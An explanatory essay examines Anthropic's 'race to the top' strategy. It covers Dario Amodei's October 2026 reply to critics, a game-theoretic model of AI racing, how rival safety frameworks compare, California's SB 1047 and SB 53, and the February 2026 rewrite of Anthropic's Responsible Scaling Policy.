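# Dario Amodei's October 2026 defense of Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy

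## Anthropic and the idea of a race to the top

On 21 October 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, posted a long reply on X to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine criticisms of the company, days after Politico published the text of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Amodei agreed that some of the nine were mistakes and took responsibility, but he rejected Calvin's overall argument and listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. His answer rests on a strategy he calls the "race to the top", which holds that if a company builds AI responsibly at the front of the field, competitors and lawmakers will adopt the same standards. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported the exchange for the news site The Next Web, and the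 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprinted the reply in full.

### The company and its founders

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other people (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He had started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He then spent about five years at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and became its vice president of research.

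He has explained his departure several times, most plainly in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Around 2019, he and a group of colleagues became convinced of what is now called the scaling hypothesis, which holds that a fairly simple learning algorithm gets better at almost every mental task when given more data and computation. OpenAI's leadership broadly accepted that. The group also concluded that such an important technology needed to be built with unusual care, and Amodei felt that the leadership was not taking this seriously. The group left at the end of 2020.

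In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei rejected two popular explanations for the founders' departure from OpenAI. He denied that they had left over its deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling products, and he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said he had left because arguing with a boss about the boss's vision gets nowhere, and it is better to leave with people you trust, run the experiment your own way and let others copy it if it works. This is Amodei's own account, and OpenAI's leaders might tell it differently. But it shows that imitation was central to how he explained Anthropic's existence well before he had to defend it against Calvin.

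Anthropic makes its money from Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models sold in several sizes. Customers can pay more for a powerful model to write software or work through a hard analysis, or less for a quick one that completes lines of code. Five days after Amodei's reply, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, reporting revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss looks worse than it is because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it came from accounting. Anthropic's shares had risen in value, so the company had to revalue notes that were effectively shares already. Cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

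Amodei's formal position matters because the strategy depends so much on his judgment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists him as chief executive and a board member, and Daniela Amodei as president and chair. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the directors. On most other matters, the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes once the shares are on sale. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

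Amodei and his critics repeatedly use three terms. The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. *Misuse* means people using a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means a model acting against its developers' intentions. A developer can guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking such requests with filters, and protecting the model from theft. Guarding against loss of control requires careful training, some way to see what is going on inside the model, and the willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic (2023) limited its first rules for itself to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would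 not have happened without it.

### How the mechanism is supposed to work

Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" early, in its 19 September 2023 announcement of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they grow more capable. As first written, it required the company to stop training stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic hoped that such a race might follow if other frontier companies adopted the same system. At this stage, the incentive was that a company that wanted a bigger model would have to solve the safety problem first, so its ambition would drive safety research.

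Amodei used the phrase under his own name about six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, and gave it a wider meaning. He wanted companies and countries to build on each other's versions of such policies. He called the RSP a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it, and hoped governments would turn the best parts of each company's policy into compulsory testing and auditing.

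By the time Amodei spoke to Fridman a year later, he was using the phrase for nearly everything Anthropic does, and he emphasized the gate less than something like social pressure. His favorite example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

1. Anthropic sets up a team and publishes its results. For three or four years the work has no commercial use at all, but it shows that a company can do this and still compete.
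2. Researchers choosing an employer notice. Some pick Anthropic because of the team, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Customers and the press can apply the same sort of pressure.
3. Rivals start teams of their own. Some are inspired. Others worry about the comparison: "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," as Amodei put it.
4. Anthropic's advantage in recruiting disappears, so it has to find some new good practice, and the round begins again.
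5. Once several companies follow a practice, lawmakers can require it of everyone, including those who would never have volunteered.

The fifth step comes from the summit speech, and the others come from the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. Amodei adds that it does not matter who wins or who started it, and that Anthropic copies good ideas from other companies too.

How strong is the pressure in the middle of this chain? Very strong, according to Amodei, who compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He has recruited thousands of candidates, and he reports that rivals become interested in a practice "almost without fail" after a few of those candidates have named it as their reason. That is a first-hand observation from someone well placed to make it, and also from someone with every reason to believe it. Interpretability teams might have multiplied anyway as the research began to produce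 results. Amodei's anecdotes cannot separate the two causes. (What rivals adopted after 2023, and how much of it lasted, is a matter of record and comes later.)

Whether a rival copies a safety practice may also depend on its cost. An interpretability team requires salaries and some computing time, which a rich company will readily pay for to attract good researchers. A safeguard that turns away paying customers or delays a release for months costs far more, and a rival may decide to disappoint a few applicants instead. Visibility matters as well. Amodei told Fridman that he wants substance and not just appearance, and that he trusts researchers to know the difference. Researchers can judge a published paper, but it is much harder for them to judge from outside how a competitor uses an unreleased model internally.

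### Why the frontier matters to him

In his October reply, Amodei claims that the forces behind the race to the top are far more effective when the company applying them is at the frontier, and much of his case depends on this. Constantin reported him as claiming that the strategy works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than he made. In his November essay, Amodei says explicitly that the race to the top still works to some extent, though with less force, for a company that is not in the lead.

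The steps above suggest why a safeguard has more influence when a leading company adopts it. If a company with a mediocre model adopts a strict safeguard, its rivals can blame the safeguard for the model's quality, but they can't say that about the company with the best model. The best researchers also choose among the leading companies, so a practice at the tenth-best laboratory has little effect on where they go.

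Amodei distinguishes this from a cruder argument that people often confuse with it, that good people must build safe AI before careless people build the dangerous kind. That would be an ordinary race, in which the example set for others would hardly matter. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field even as it pushes others to improve, and he calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly. He argues that because many actors can build powerful AI, the question is whether the total risk is lower with Anthropic in the field than without it.

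Anthropic had a first version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but held it back for roughly six months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the founders were unsure whether it was safe and whether they wanted to be the ones to start a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT then started the race. Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences for Anthropic.

### The race to the bottom, in a model

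Amodei contrasts his strategy with a race to the bottom, in which companies rush products out and neglect the risks, as Fortune (2025) summarized his view. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*, years before Anthropic existed. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

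A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. How much safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken then depends on what the rival would do.

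- If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- To overtake, the rival has to make up the gap *d* by cutting precautions, so its own safety must fall to just under *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *d*.
- Staying behind is at least as good when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the rival a reason to overtake, and safety cannot exceed 1. The leader therefore chooses *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*), which is the result Armstrong and his co-authors give. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival then gains nothing by overtaking, since its expected payoff is 0.2 either way.

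| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |

Halving the lead raises the risk from 60% to 80%, while halving the enmity instead lowers it to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

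Anthropic's supporters and critics can both use this model. A lead gives a company room for precautions, which is more or less what Amodei means when he says that Anthropic has given up parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. But in the model, a strong second company raises the risk simply by being close behind, because the leader then has less room for precautions. Additional teams raise the risk further. When enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula for the average risk with *n* teams reduces to *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. On these assumptions, a new frontier company has to do a lot of good by example just to offset the risk it adds by entering the race.

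The model omits that good, which is its largest omission here. In the model, teams never copy each other's precautions and have no recruits to impress or customers to lose, so the only benefit a team gets from extra safety is a lower chance of disaster if it wins. Amodei is in effect disputing the assumption that safety should be subtracted from a team's score. If a reputation for safety attracts better researchers, their added capability makes up for some of the speed the team loses to precautions.

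Suppose, in a change to the model that is not in the paper, that each unit of safety reduces speed by only *k* units. The rival then has to cut its precautions by *d*/*k* to overtake, and the leader can maintain a safety level of *s* = *d*/(*ke*), again up to 1. If *k* is one half, the risk in the first row of the table falls from 60% to 20%. Suppose also that a statute forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.5. A rival trailing by 0.2 cannot legally overtake a leader at 0.7, so the leader can hold that level and the risk falls to 30%. These numbers illustrate the direction of the effects, not their size in the real industry. They suggest that Amodei's fifth step matters because a legal minimum stops a rival from abandoning precautions, whereas voluntary imitation only reduces how much they slow a company down.

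In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter proposed adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety just to make a system useful. The paper's model also treats the race as a single event with one winner and one random draw. Actual companies release a series of AI systems and watch what the others do, so they have time to imitate each other, and a company that regrets its caution has time to drop it.

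The paper finds that risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is awkward for a strategy built on openness. Amodei's mechanism requires rivals to see Anthropic's safeguards rather than its capability, but a detailed public report on a model's risks tends to reveal how capable the model is.

### What early backers thought they had heard

Some of the people closest to Anthropic in its first years believed it had promised not to lead, which is odd if leading is so useful to the strategy. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that the company's earliest funding came partly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A company that studied frontier models without pushing the frontier forward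 would have appealed to such backers.

The argument became public when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and many readers thought its largest model, Opus, was better than anything else then available. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a later model, Amodei had given Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The pseudonymous writer Gwern had the same understanding. The post says that this was the general feeling around Anthropic in 2022. It concedes that this was never a hard public commitment, but criticizes the company for doing nothing to clear up the confusion.

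Anthropic employees, however, have reportedly said that the company never explicitly promised to hold back, and that doing so was at most a priority in its early years. Other defenders doubt that investors would have put billions into a deliberately inferior product. The public record partly supports them. *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic* quotes a 2023 article about a leaked fund-raising document, in which the company sought up to $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the strongest at the time. Nobody who read that document could have expected Anthropic to stay in second place. But the document dates from long after the first investments, and it cannot show what Amodei told Moskovitz in private.

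The evidence for a promise is also thin. According to a participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum debate about the Claude 3 release, Moskovitz says there was a commitment, and senior staff privately gave people in AI safety the impression that the company would stay behind the frontier or at it, but nobody has quotes. Staying behind the frontier is a very different commitment from staying at it, and "meaningfully" is also open to interpretation. Several people probably formed the same impression independently, and the delayed release of the first Claude shows that the impression had some basis in how Anthropic behaved. This evidence can't establish whether anyone made a promise.

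Amodei's reply to Calvin hints at what happened in between. He says Anthropic has held the basic theory for many years, but he calls the advantage of being at the frontier "one lesson I've learned repeatedly." That wording would fit a company that began by holding back and later changed its mind. A change of mind is more forgivable than a broken promise, though a backer who had invested on the earlier understanding would still have wanted to hear about it from Anthropic.

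## What rivals and lawmakers adopted, 2023 to 2025

Safety policies are the best test of whether Anthropic's example raised standards elsewhere, because Anthropic published the first one, its rivals later wrote their own, and outside researchers have compared them clause by clause.

### From one policy to twelve

The RSP of September 2023 uses if-then rules. Anthropic sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and each level requires stricter safeguards than the one below. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 would cover any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if world-class testers could still find a meaningful risk of such misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest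 in such policies, repeated the company's wish for rivals to adopt similar ones.

Five weeks after the RSP appeared, OpenAI (2023) wrote in an update for the UK's AI safety summit that it was developing a "Preparedness Framework". It published the finished document in December 2023, according to OpenAI (2025). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These two frameworks and the RSP were the only detailed policies in existence when governments and companies met in Seoul later that month, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

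At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed a common set of promises, summarized in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to say which risks it considered intolerable. It also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

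Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

### What the policies share

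In its later edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the 12 policies for the same basic parts.

| Part of the policy | Policies that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | none |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
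| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Rules on how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

OpenAI's policy closely resembles Anthropic's in places. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's requires them for a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat.

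The promises that would cost companies the most to keep are among those they most often left out. Every policy provides for some safeguards and some accountability, but a third don't specify when the company would stop developing a model. Companies have commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying their main product, whatever they think about catastrophes, which may explain why they promise protection against theft even though strong security is expensive.

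### How the policies score

METR recorded only whether a policy addressed a subject. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a much stricter standard, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored each of the 12 policies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

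| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
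| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little, because a single judgment on the scale often moves a score by 25 points. A company that took the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row). In 2023 Amodei hoped that companies would build on each other's policies, but on this evidence most had barely started. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could adopt its competitors' arrangements without new research.

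Several of Anthropic's most distinctive practices had not spread. It was the only company with a clearly described executive responsible for its policy, and the only one with a separate body like the Long-Term Benefit Trust to receive its risk reports. It alone promised not to use non-disparagement contracts to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had things to learn from others too: G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits of compliance and had a management committee for AI risk. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy.)

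Two companies revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were at work, and both loosened them. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in many places. Google DeepMind removed a numerical benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research and added a provision that let it weigh a model's risk against what competitors had already released. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones had already created most of the danger. Clauses like these let a company use a competitor's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

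Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its document. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. Anthropic's scores are also for version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, not the February 2026 version, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

A second grading covers the companies' conduct as well as their paperwork. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each grade is the average of the experts' scores on the American scale, where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI,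 DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers were not neutral. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) quoted a statement in which the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff." One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, where Calvin works. Still, the reviewers ranked Anthropic first, so hostility to the company can't explain much of what they found. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

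However, the highest grade for companies' plans to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control rose slightly. No company got more than a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the top grade in the next edition, in summer 2026, was a C−. The 2026 reviewers noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although they thought the frameworks had "weak teeth".

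### Whether Anthropic was the cause

Rivals' policies could resemble Anthropic's because they copied it, because governments asked every company for the same thing, or because the companies all listened to the same advisers. In *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the tension between Anthropic's mission and its growth, Dubach (2026) points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain the similarity, which makes the race to the top harder to disprove than it looks.

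The advisers mattered, since Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals, which became METR, with originating the kind of framework that inspired the RSP. In his prepared remarks to the UK summit, Amodei also traced the idea to the Alignment Research Center, then ARC Evals' parent organization. Its inventors could have taken the idea to another company if Anthropic had turned it down.

Governments also pushed companies to adopt these policies. OpenAI wrote its October 2023 update because a summit was coming, and the update reported progress on voluntary commitments from that July, two months before the RSP existed. Nine of the 12 policies appeared only after all or most of their publishers had signed commitments at Seoul. It seems unlikely that Naver or Amazon wrote a framework mainly because job candidates admired Anthropic's.

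Dates can't distinguish between these explanations, but shared details peculiar to Anthropic might, since rivals would be unlikely to come up with them independently. Amodei said he had devised the AI Safety Levels himself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted the general if-then structure that the advisers had been promoting, but not his levels. Rivals didn't adopt Anthropic's unusual governance arrangements either. This leaves only weak evidence that they copied Anthropic in particular, though a competitor has an obvious reason to rename whatever it borrows.

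Being first probably still gave Anthropic some influence. Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company makes a specific commitment, others find it harder to call the commitment impractical. For three months, Amodei spent 10 to 20% of his time on the RSP, and a co-founder spent half. Anyone drafting a policy afterward could use it as a worked example, as could the officials who prepared the Seoul promises. Most likely, Anthropic made the idea respectable and governments then spread it. OpenAI might have published its own policy in December 2023 anyway, but only people inside OpenAI could say.

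### The fight over SB 1047

In the last step of Amodei's theory, lawmakers turn voluntary practices into rules for everyone. California first seriously tested that step in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Encode co-sponsored.

In its later form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, get outside audits, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Earlier drafts would have created a new state agency to oversee these requirements and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred.

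In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to hold developers responsible mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing precautions in advance, and it wanted courts to consider how good the developer's safety protocol had been. It asked legislators to drop the new agency and objected to a rule that would have made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computing power.

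In August, legislators agreed to part of this, removing the agency and restricting penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

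Critics in the AI safety movement have held this against Anthropic ever since. In online essays in 2025, some accused the company of systematically weakening strong regulation while maintaining a reputation for supporting it. They said it had lobbied against the advance enforcement, the agency and the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, and alleged that Amazon, a major investor that sells cloud computing, had influenced its position. The harshest accusation is that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and ended up better than its rivals only because its own employees pushed. The critics also described similar lobbying in Europe and over a New York bill, and argued that staff should stop assuming their leaders will keep promises that become expensive.

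Amodei gave his side in a December 2026 post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says Anthropic quickly concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that every large company detested it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not count as large. He is fairly sure the original bill never had a chance of becoming law.

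So Amodei looked for a compromise. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, reading skeptics, studying how laws had worked in other industries, drafting several alternative designs, and writing most of the letter that proposed amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry not to oppose the amended bill. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided the bill was still too strict, and he would not concede more. He sent his cautious letter and called the governor. Meanwhile, an investor had threatened him in terms he compares to the mafia's, demanding that Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

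Amodei also argues that safety advocates pushed a bill that was too strong and made it a partisan cause on social media, and so unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition that dominated the next two years.

Amodei is probably right on the narrow point that Newsom would not have signed the stronger bill, since he vetoed a milder version and the same companies would have opposed the original. But critics wanted one of the few frontier developers to back the strong bill loudly from the start, and none did. The compromise did not win Newsom's signature either, and it left the next round of bargaining to start from a weaker text, which is a disadvantage if a failed bill sets expectations for its successor.

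Amodei's account also raises a problem for the race to the top. By the summer of 2024, the largest AI companies had promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks and keep to limits they set themselves. If he describes their feelings correctly, they then fought a law that would have held them to similar commitments. Anthropic's example had helped to secure their promises but had done very little to make them accept enforcement.

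### SB 53 and Anthropic's part in it

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation.

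This is the strategy's clearest success in these years. The kind of safety framework that Anthropic had published voluntarily became compulsory in California, where most American frontier companies are based, so a company can no longer delete its framework when a competitor gets ahead.

SB 53 holds companies to the commitments in their own frameworks, but a company can still write a vague framework. The law also omits SB 1047's duty to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model. Because companies can now be fined for breaking a firm promise, but probably not a loose one, their lawyers have a new reason to prefer "may" to "will". SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed which employees qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

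In his December post, Amodei rejects the view that Anthropic lent its reputation to a weakened law and got credit for supporting regulation. He says Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which the bill's drafters used as one of their sources. He says they then had to compromise to get at least one other large AI company to stay neutral, and he thinks SB 1047 lacked that neutrality. He also says Anthropic described SB 53 at the time as only a beginning.

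Amodei doesn't describe what the stronger draft contained, so his account doesn't show how much the compromise weakened it. He says that SB 53 later allowed Anthropic to promote stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key role in an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which SB 53 does not. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, including Encode's founder, complained that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said about safety diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, but did not include Anthropic in that criticism.

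The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. Google and OpenAI had been the first two companies to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework.

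## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic rewrote its own voluntary policy, the RSP. The company had previously committed to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. Under the third version of the RSP, it commits to stop in that situation only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are being just as careful.

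### How the old policy worked

In a footnote to its 2023 promise to pause, Anthropic said it would not treat its own model as less dangerous just because competitors had also released dangerous models, since doing so would encourage a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, had four capability thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research.

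| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic needed in place |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 3 protection against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program | Level 4 protection against both, with details to follow |
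| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Level 3 protection against theft, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least Level 4 protection against theft, including by states |

To set the last threshold, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 and improvements made after training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold growth a year. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

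Anthropic tested a model fully when it was much more capable than the last one tested, or after six months of accumulated improvements. If the testers could not show that the model was comfortably below a threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the decision and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was the risk of theft, delete it. It also had to pause training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate.

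This pause was narrower than it sounds. It depended only on protection against theft, so Anthropic could keep training a model while its defenses against misuse were unfinished. Hacking ability had no threshold at all, only a promise to keep studying it. (Version 3 has no threshold for it either, although Anthropic first held a model with strong hacking ability in the month it published that version.)

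Anthropic had already loosened some promises. In 2023 it promised to define tests for Level 4 before training any Level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated Level 3 safeguards. In May it decided that Level 3 security need not stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle its models, reasoning that too few people could do this to affect the risk much. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online article about the release of Claude Opus 4, suggested that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

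### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The old policy treated these as the same. In the quotations below, "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall behind | "we commit to pause the scaling" (2023); "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (2025) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry |
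| Dangerous models at other companies | "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk (2023) | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |
| Safeguards still to be built | "Required Safeguards" (2025) | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Higher safety levels | "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" (2023) | "a specific list of controls is overly rigid" |

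Anthropic's own plan differs most from its recommendation for the industry on AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state or the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan mostly describes activities rather than a result: funding unconventional security research, keeping and analyzing logs of all its critical development work, and testing Claude's behavior systematically. Anthropic expects to lead the industry but gives no guarantee.

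Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when the lead does.
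- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a competitor merely develops a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

Nothing obliges Anthropic to wait if a rival is close behind and either is careless or might be, for all Anthropic can tell. This seems the most likely situation. The leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues behaves in much the same way, taking as much care as its lead allows.

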